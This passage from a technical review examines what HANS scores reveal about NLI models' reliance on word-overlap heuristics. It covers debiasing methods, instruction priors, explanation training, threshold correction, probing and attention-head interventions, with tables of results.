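| HANS overall | 52.4 ± 1.7% | 63.8 ± 4.1% |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8% | 54.3 ± 18.9% |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2% | 15.3 ± 2.7% |
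| HANS, non-entailed constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9% | 29.0 ± 1.9% |

The gain on non-entailed lexical overlap items is large but varies widely between the three runs, which scored 37%, 51% and 75%. The first two scores fall within the 5% to 55% range of a hundred ordinary BERT runs from 2019. Published accuracy on the entailment half fell only from about 99% to 95%, so only a small part of the improvement can come from answering "non-entailment" more often.

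The overall score of 63.8% is also no higher than Liu and colleagues' BERT-base got with ordinary training. Differences in training set-up between groups can evidently change the HANS score as much as debiasing does, so gains are comparable only within one paper. RoBERTa-base started much higher and gained less, rising from 74.5% to 78.0%.

UNMASK looks for shortcuts in MNLI, not in HANS, but it found the one that HANS tests. In a comparison with simpler search methods, Ravuru and Srivastava also built the weak model from single words that go with a label, with no measure of overlap. BERT still got 40% of the non-entailed lexical overlap items right, about twice as many as any of the three ordinary runs could have got, given their average and spread. UNMASK's patterns gave 51% with the same random seed. A good part of the gain may therefore come from some more general effect of the training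 method and not from targeting overlap.

Tests other than HANS showed little sign of better generalisation. Accuracy on SNLI stayed the same. A variant with additional weighting did best on HANS, at 65.0%, but scored 23–30% on the three rounds of ANLI, which is below chance.

### Stating the rule in words

Another option with a small training set is to tell the model which heuristic to avoid. Gao and colleagues, who designed the arithmetic task with two equally good rules, tried this on natural language inference in September 2026. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with LoRA on 1,000 MNLI pairs. Based on the original count of MNLI pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, a random sample of that size has about an even chance of containing at least one.

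They wrote two instructions, which they call priors. The positive one tells the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to answer "entailment" just because the words match. The negative one tells it to do the opposite. Each training pair appears three times, once alone and once after each instruction, always with its correct label. The loss is

$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

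where $L_0$ is the ordinary loss, $L_+$ the loss after the positive instruction and $L_-$ the loss after the negative one. The minus sign means that training makes the correct answer less likely after the bad instruction. That part has a small weight, with $\gamma = 0.1$. At test time the model sees neither instruction.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS overall | Entailment half | Non-entailment half |
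|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, good instruction in the input | 91.7% | 70.6% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both instructions in the loss | 91.5% | 73.1% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 92.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, good instruction in the input | 92.8% | 71.5% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, both instructions in the loss | 92.9% | 74.7% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

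The gains of 3.5 and 2.5 points on HANS come almost entirely from the non-entailment half, while accuracy fell only slightly on the entailment half and on MNLI. The gains are small compared with the variation between few-shot runs in other studies, and the table doesn't include the spread between seeds. Both models still got about half of the non-entailed items wrong.

HANS wasn't used to choose the settings or checkpoints. But the instructions name all three of its heuristics, so HANS can only show whether the models learned to avoid the heuristics they were told to avoid. The paper doesn't test them on any other shortcut. The penalty on distance from pretrained weights is more informative about generalisation, because it targets no particular heuristic and also helped on other tests.

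### Explaining the answers

Explanations could provide similar guidance for individual pairs. Zhou and Tan (2021) wrote explanation templates for HANS in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. For a premise that begins "The psychologist by the programmers", for example, the explanation is that the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist.

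One study divided HANS into 118 fine-grained templates and trained on four fifths of them, with 1 to 16 examples per template, or roughly 90 to 1,500 pairs in total. One BERT-based model learned to generate explanations, and a BERT classifier then took the two sentences and the generated explanation as input. The test pairs used familiar or new templates, with familiar or new words.

The classifier with explanations did worse in every test condition than one trained only on the labels. The generated explanations were often worded much like the correct ones but got the important parts wrong. When the test sentences contained new words, 99% of the explanations mentioned people or places that were in neither sentence. Training the models first on human explanations for SNLI reduced this to around 60% and improved accuracy on new templates and words, but using explanations still didn't beat using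 labels alone.

Accuracy rose sharply when Zhou and Tan gave the classifier the correct explanations at test time. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the phrase "we do not know" occurs only in explanations of non-entailment and so reveals the label.

This experiment trains models directly on HANS templates and tests them only on similar ones. The new templates are also an easier test than the constructions McCoy and colleagues left out of training, because the random split can put one version of a construction in the training set and a close variant in the test set.

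## What can be inferred from a low or a high HANS score?

Researchers often treat a HANS score as evidence of whether a model uses word overlap. For example, *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, after ordinary fine-tuning, models often gave a low probability to the correct answer on non-entailed items, and concludes that they used overlap to predict entailment. Such low probabilities were much rarer after training with the paper's own method, and the paper concludes that these models no longer had an obvious bias.

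The inference from a low score has three steps:

1. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" for every HANS item.
2. This model answers "entailment" for nearly every HANS item.
3. So this model follows the lexical overlap heuristic.

The second step already requires the scores on both halves of HANS. Many of the totals that Boglioni and colleagues report are near 50%, and guessing could also produce such totals.

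Even with both halves, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a model could give the same answers for another reason. McCoy and colleagues say only that their models' behaviour is "consistent with" the heuristics. Bayes' rule shows how much the errors can add:

$$\frac{P(\text{heuristic} \mid \text{errors})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{errors})} = \frac{P(\text{heuristic})}{P(\text{rival})} \times \frac{P(\text{errors} \mid \text{heuristic})}{P(\text{errors} \mid \text{rival})}$$

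A score near zero on the non-entailment half practically rules out guessing. But if a rival explanation also predicts that the model will answer "entailment" nearly everywhere, the last fraction is close to 1 and the errors don't favour either explanation.

### A lean towards "entailment"

A model may answer "entailment" too readily for reasons unrelated to overlap. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, prompted 12 open models with SNLI and MNLI pairs and found a strong general preference for "entailment". Llama 3.1 8B never answered "contradiction". The models answered with the digits 0, 1 and 2, where 1 stood for entailment, so they may have preferred the digit 1 rather than entailment itself.

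A model can also lean towards entailment on HANS but not on ordinary pairs. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested Tev1-0.8B, a small model that writes no text and only returns the probability that a statement is true. Its average probability of entailment was 0.34 on 300 SNLI pairs, a third of which were entailed, and 0.77 on 300 HANS items, half of which were entailed. It got 65% of the HANS items right.

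So a fixed preference for "true" can't explain this model's HANS answers. Word overlap could explain them, but so could a tendency to say "true" on unfamiliar material. Delaunay also asked the model whether patients in invented emergency notes needed immediate care. It gave "true" an average probability of 0.69, although only a third of the notes were in the "immediate" category. If "true" was correct only for those notes, the model also favoured "true" too much on a task that has nothing to do with word overlap.

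Sentence length is another possible cause. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists a hypothesis more than five words shorter than its premise as a cue for entailment, separate from high overlap. Some HANS items contain both cues. For example, the premise "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" is six words longer than the hypothesis "The senators ran". But in items that swap subject and object, the premise and hypothesis are equally long, and BERT got 0% on those items in 2019. A length difference can't explain that failure, though a preference for "entailment" on any short hypothesis could.

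### Not knowing the construction

A model that has never learned what "unless" does can't be expected to reject "The senators ran". Not knowing the word explains why the model can't work out the answer, but not why its errors all go in the same direction. To err that consistently, the model must also have a default answer for sentences it doesn't understand, and the overlap heuristic may be that default. A model can therefore both fail to understand a construction and rely on a heuristic.

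The remedy for a low HANS score depends on whether the model can already tell subjects from objects. If BERT could, as McCoy and colleagues argued, changing the fine-tuning data could be enough. A model that can't would need to learn the distinction first. This may well be true of a small model that has barely learned the task, but its HANS score alone wouldn't show it.

### Input unlike the training data

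The best case for blaming unfamiliar input comes from a classifier designed to be unable to use overlap. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, turned the task around. An ordinary classifier reads two sentences and predicts a label. Theirs takes a label and part of the text and predicts the rest of the text:

1. Put the premise and hypothesis side by side, and mask every word that occurs in only one of them.
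2. For each label, calculate how probable the masked words are, given that label and the visible words.
3. Choose the label that makes the masked words most probable.

If $B$ is the visible text, $R$ the masked words and $y$ the label, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid B, R) = \frac{p(R \mid y, B)\, p(y \mid B)}{\sum_{y'} p(R \mid y', B)\, p(y' \mid B)}.$$

Asael and colleagues set $p(y \mid B)$ to one third for every label, so the shared words alone can't favour any label. The method seems to have worked. On MNLI, their classifier's predictions had a correlation of −0.04 with those of a model that saw only the shared words, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary classifier.

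Yet the generative classifier scored only 50.7% on the lexical overlap items of HANS, 57.7% on the subsequence items and 53.2% on the constituent items. Asael and colleagues suggest that the amount of overlap in HANS was too different from that in the training data. The training pairs often had 20 or 30 tokens and shared only one or two, while HANS pairs share all but one or two. The model was therefore trained on inputs full of masks and tested on inputs with almost none.

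They didn't test this explanation, and there are others. The classifier was poor at inference in general, with 63.7% on MNLI against 86.4% for the ordinary one. Its design also removes the information that some HANS items require. In "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", every word occurs in both sentences, so there is nothing to mask. $R$ is then empty, $p(R \mid y, B)$ is 1 for every label, and the formula gives each label a probability of one third. Even a perfectly trained version could only guess. (The real model reproduces the whole text, so small differences in how well it copies the words decide its answer.)

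Whichever explanation is right, this model has a low HANS total and no sign of relying on overlap, so a low total alone does not prove that a model relies on overlap.

Unfamiliar sentences are a weaker explanation for BERT's errors on HANS, because Rajaee and colleagues found much the same errors on SNLI's full-overlap pairs, which people had written about photos. Non-entailed pairs with full overlap are also rare in training data, so they are unfamiliar in one sense, but that rarity is also thought to cause the heuristic.

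### What can produce a high score

Many papers on debiasing emphasise accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS, which a model can raise just by predicting "non-entailment" more often. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT-base with product of experts, using a very small BERT as the weak model. Accuracy on the non-entailment half rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but accuracy on the other half fell from 98.5% to 71.6%, so overall accuracy rose by only three points.

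The study of meaning graphs by Min and colleagues, published in June 2025, contains a more extreme case. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI with different inputs. Some versions received an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence, a graph that links each event to the people and things involved in it. The next table gives averages over ten runs. (The accuracies on the two halves are calculated from the other two columns and may be off by a point.)

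| Input to BERT | HANS overall | Items called "entailment" | Entailment half | Non-entailment half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 52% | 94.7% | 97% | 7% |
| Sentences and graphs written as text | 47% | 13.4% | 10% | 84% |
| Sentences and graphs encoded by a graph network | 49% | 13.1% | 12% | 86% |
| Graphs written as text, no sentences | 51% | 98.3% | 99% | 3% |

Adding the graphs as text raised accuracy on the non-entailment half by 76 points but lowered it on the entailment half by 86, so the overall score fell slightly below chance. The model no longer labelled every pair with high overlap as entailment, but it had not learned to distinguish entailment from non-entailment. It even labelled "Clearly the bankers waited" and "The bankers waited" as non-entailment.

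The model trained on sentences and graphs together labelled 25% of HANS items as entailments when it received only the sentences, and 85% when it received only the graphs. Both formats were new to it, so unfamiliar input can bias a model towards either answer.

A bias toward either label can't raise the overall score above 50%, so a high overall score needs a different explanation. The model may have learned the right answer for particular templates, as BERT largely did when McCoy and colleagues trained it on all 30. A model could also learn these answers in pretraining if its data included HANS items with their answers. Outsiders can't check this when the data is undisclosed.

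A model's HANS score can also rise without such practice. Rajaee and colleagues gave BERT extra training on about 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simpler model had failed to learn or had forgotten. This raised its HANS score from 63.9% to 73.8%, with 91.8% on the entailment half and 55.9% on the non-entailment half. The extra pairs included 782 non-entailed ones with full overlap, the MNLI pairs closest to the hard half of HANS. When these were left out, BERT still scored 71.7%, and leaving them out made no noticeable difference for RoBERTa-base.

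### Moving the decision threshold

A model's probabilities can show whether it fails to distinguish the items or just answers "entailment" too readily. Suppose that two models give these probabilities of entailment to six HANS items:

| Item | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entailment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Entailment | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Entailment | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Non-entailment | 0.85 | 0.95 |
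| 5 | Non-entailment | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 6 | Non-entailment | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, both models answer "entailment" six times and score 50%. But model A gives every entailed item a higher probability than every non-entailed one, so it gets all six right if we raise the threshold to 0.9. Model B gives the same probabilities to both groups, so it scores 50% at any threshold.

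The usual measure of this difference is the AUC, the chance that a random entailed item gets a higher probability than a random non-entailed one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B.

Bhatt and Ivanova's correction finds a new threshold automatically. Much as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, they subtract each answer's average score (here a log probability), estimated from a small set of items with balanced labels. With two answers, this amounts to subtracting the average log-odds. For model A's six items, the average of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is about 2.16, so the new threshold is a probability of about 0.90. With averages estimated from 100 items, the correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MNLI from 49.2% to 59.1%.

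A correction estimated on MNLI won't necessarily work on HANS, though. When Bhatt and Ivanova transferred corrections between datasets with the same type of question, only 22% of transfers kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. The figure was 10% for transfers between models or prompts. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) reports a similar problem in a factual task, where good ranking did not ensure that a threshold worked in new scenarios.

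A high AUC is therefore not a substitute for high accuracy. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) compared automatic text-scoring systems and found that the one with the third-best average AUC had the best expected accuracy. For HANS, the AUC shows whether the model can separate the items, and accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance shows whether a user would benefit.

A badly placed threshold doesn't explain every low score. Before any fine-tuning, Rajaee and colleagues' BERT split its answers almost evenly between the two labels and still did little better than chance, so moving the threshold would probably not have helped much. After fine-tuning on 16 examples per label, the standard deviation across three runs was only 1.3 points for the overall score, but 16.5 and 13.9 points for the two halves of HANS. The runs differed greatly in how readily they answered "entailment", but hardly at all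 in how well they distinguished entailment from non-entailment.

Moving the threshold also doesn't show why a model leans toward entailment. Model A could be adding a fixed amount of evidence for entailment whenever all the words match, and a smaller amount based on sentence structure. This would be a weaker form of the overlap heuristic, and a higher threshold would hide it on HANS because every item there has full overlap. On ordinary pairs, the same threshold might make the model reject too many true entailments.

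### Minimal pairs and new templates

Two items that differ only in what determines the answer can rule out several explanations at once. Min and colleagues give the premise "The judge and the president advised the scientist", which entails "The judge advised the scientist" but not "The scientist advised the judge". Both hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that used only overlap, length or vocabulary would have to give them the same answer.

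One can count such a pair as correct only if the model gets both answers right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random between the two answers scores 25% on average. A less strict test counts how often the model gives the entailed hypothesis the higher probability of entailment, so the result doesn't depend on the threshold.

Changing the overlap while keeping the correct answer the same also helps. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier test that added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers the share of matching words. If a model then answers "entailment" less often, the lower overlap is a likely reason, although the odd phrase itself could also be the cause.

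A model could still succeed on minimal pairs by learning a rule about one construction. It might have learned how "was paid by" works, for example, and fail on relative clauses. Zhou and Tan's design can check this, because it tests familiar and new words in both familiar and new templates. A model that had memorised sentences should do worse as soon as the words change. A model that had learned templates should handle a new sentence like "The administrators near the penciller supported the lyricist" if the template is familiar, but fail if the template is new. A model with a more general ability should do well even when both the words and the template are new.

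### Looking and intervening inside the model

Checking whether a model represents word overlap internally may not settle the question. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's vector for a sentence pair whether all the words in the hypothesis occur in the premise. With ordinary fine-tuning, the probe was right 88.8% of the time, and BERT got 38.9% of the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS right. With the debiasing method that did best on those items, BERT got 75.3% of them right, but the probe's accuracy also rose, to 93.6%.

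The models that made fewer overlap errors represented overlap more clearly, possibly because a model needs to detect full overlap to avoid errors on those pairs. A probe can show that a model contains this information but can't show whether the model uses it to choose an answer. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change.

An experiment in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, from April 2026, does this for sentence structure. The researchers first looked for attention heads (components that move information between words) that help models process sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where the model has to connect "who" with the missing object of "liked". To find them, they ran the model on two nearly identical sentences, copied one component's output from the first run into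 the second, and measured how much the prediction changed.

They then multiplied the output of the relevant heads in Gemma 3 1B IT by a constant and tested the model on HANS with a few examples in the prompt:

| Multiplier | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3% |
| 1.2 | 53.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.9% |

The steady rise is some evidence that these heads affect the answers, but the gain is small and the researchers ran each experiment only once. They don't report the model's probabilities or separate scores for the two halves of HANS, so the gain could come from either better use of structure or a weaker bias. They also didn't compare these heads with others, and amplifying an arbitrary set might have had a similar effect.

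A breakdown by template would help to decide between these explanations. In "The scientists who affected the colorists helped the psychotherapists", the model has to connect "who" with its place in the relative clause, much as it does in the sentences used to find the heads. If amplifying those heads helps the model use sentence structure, the gain should be larger on relative clauses than on items that open with an adverb. The gain should also appear in both halves, or the AUC should at least rise.
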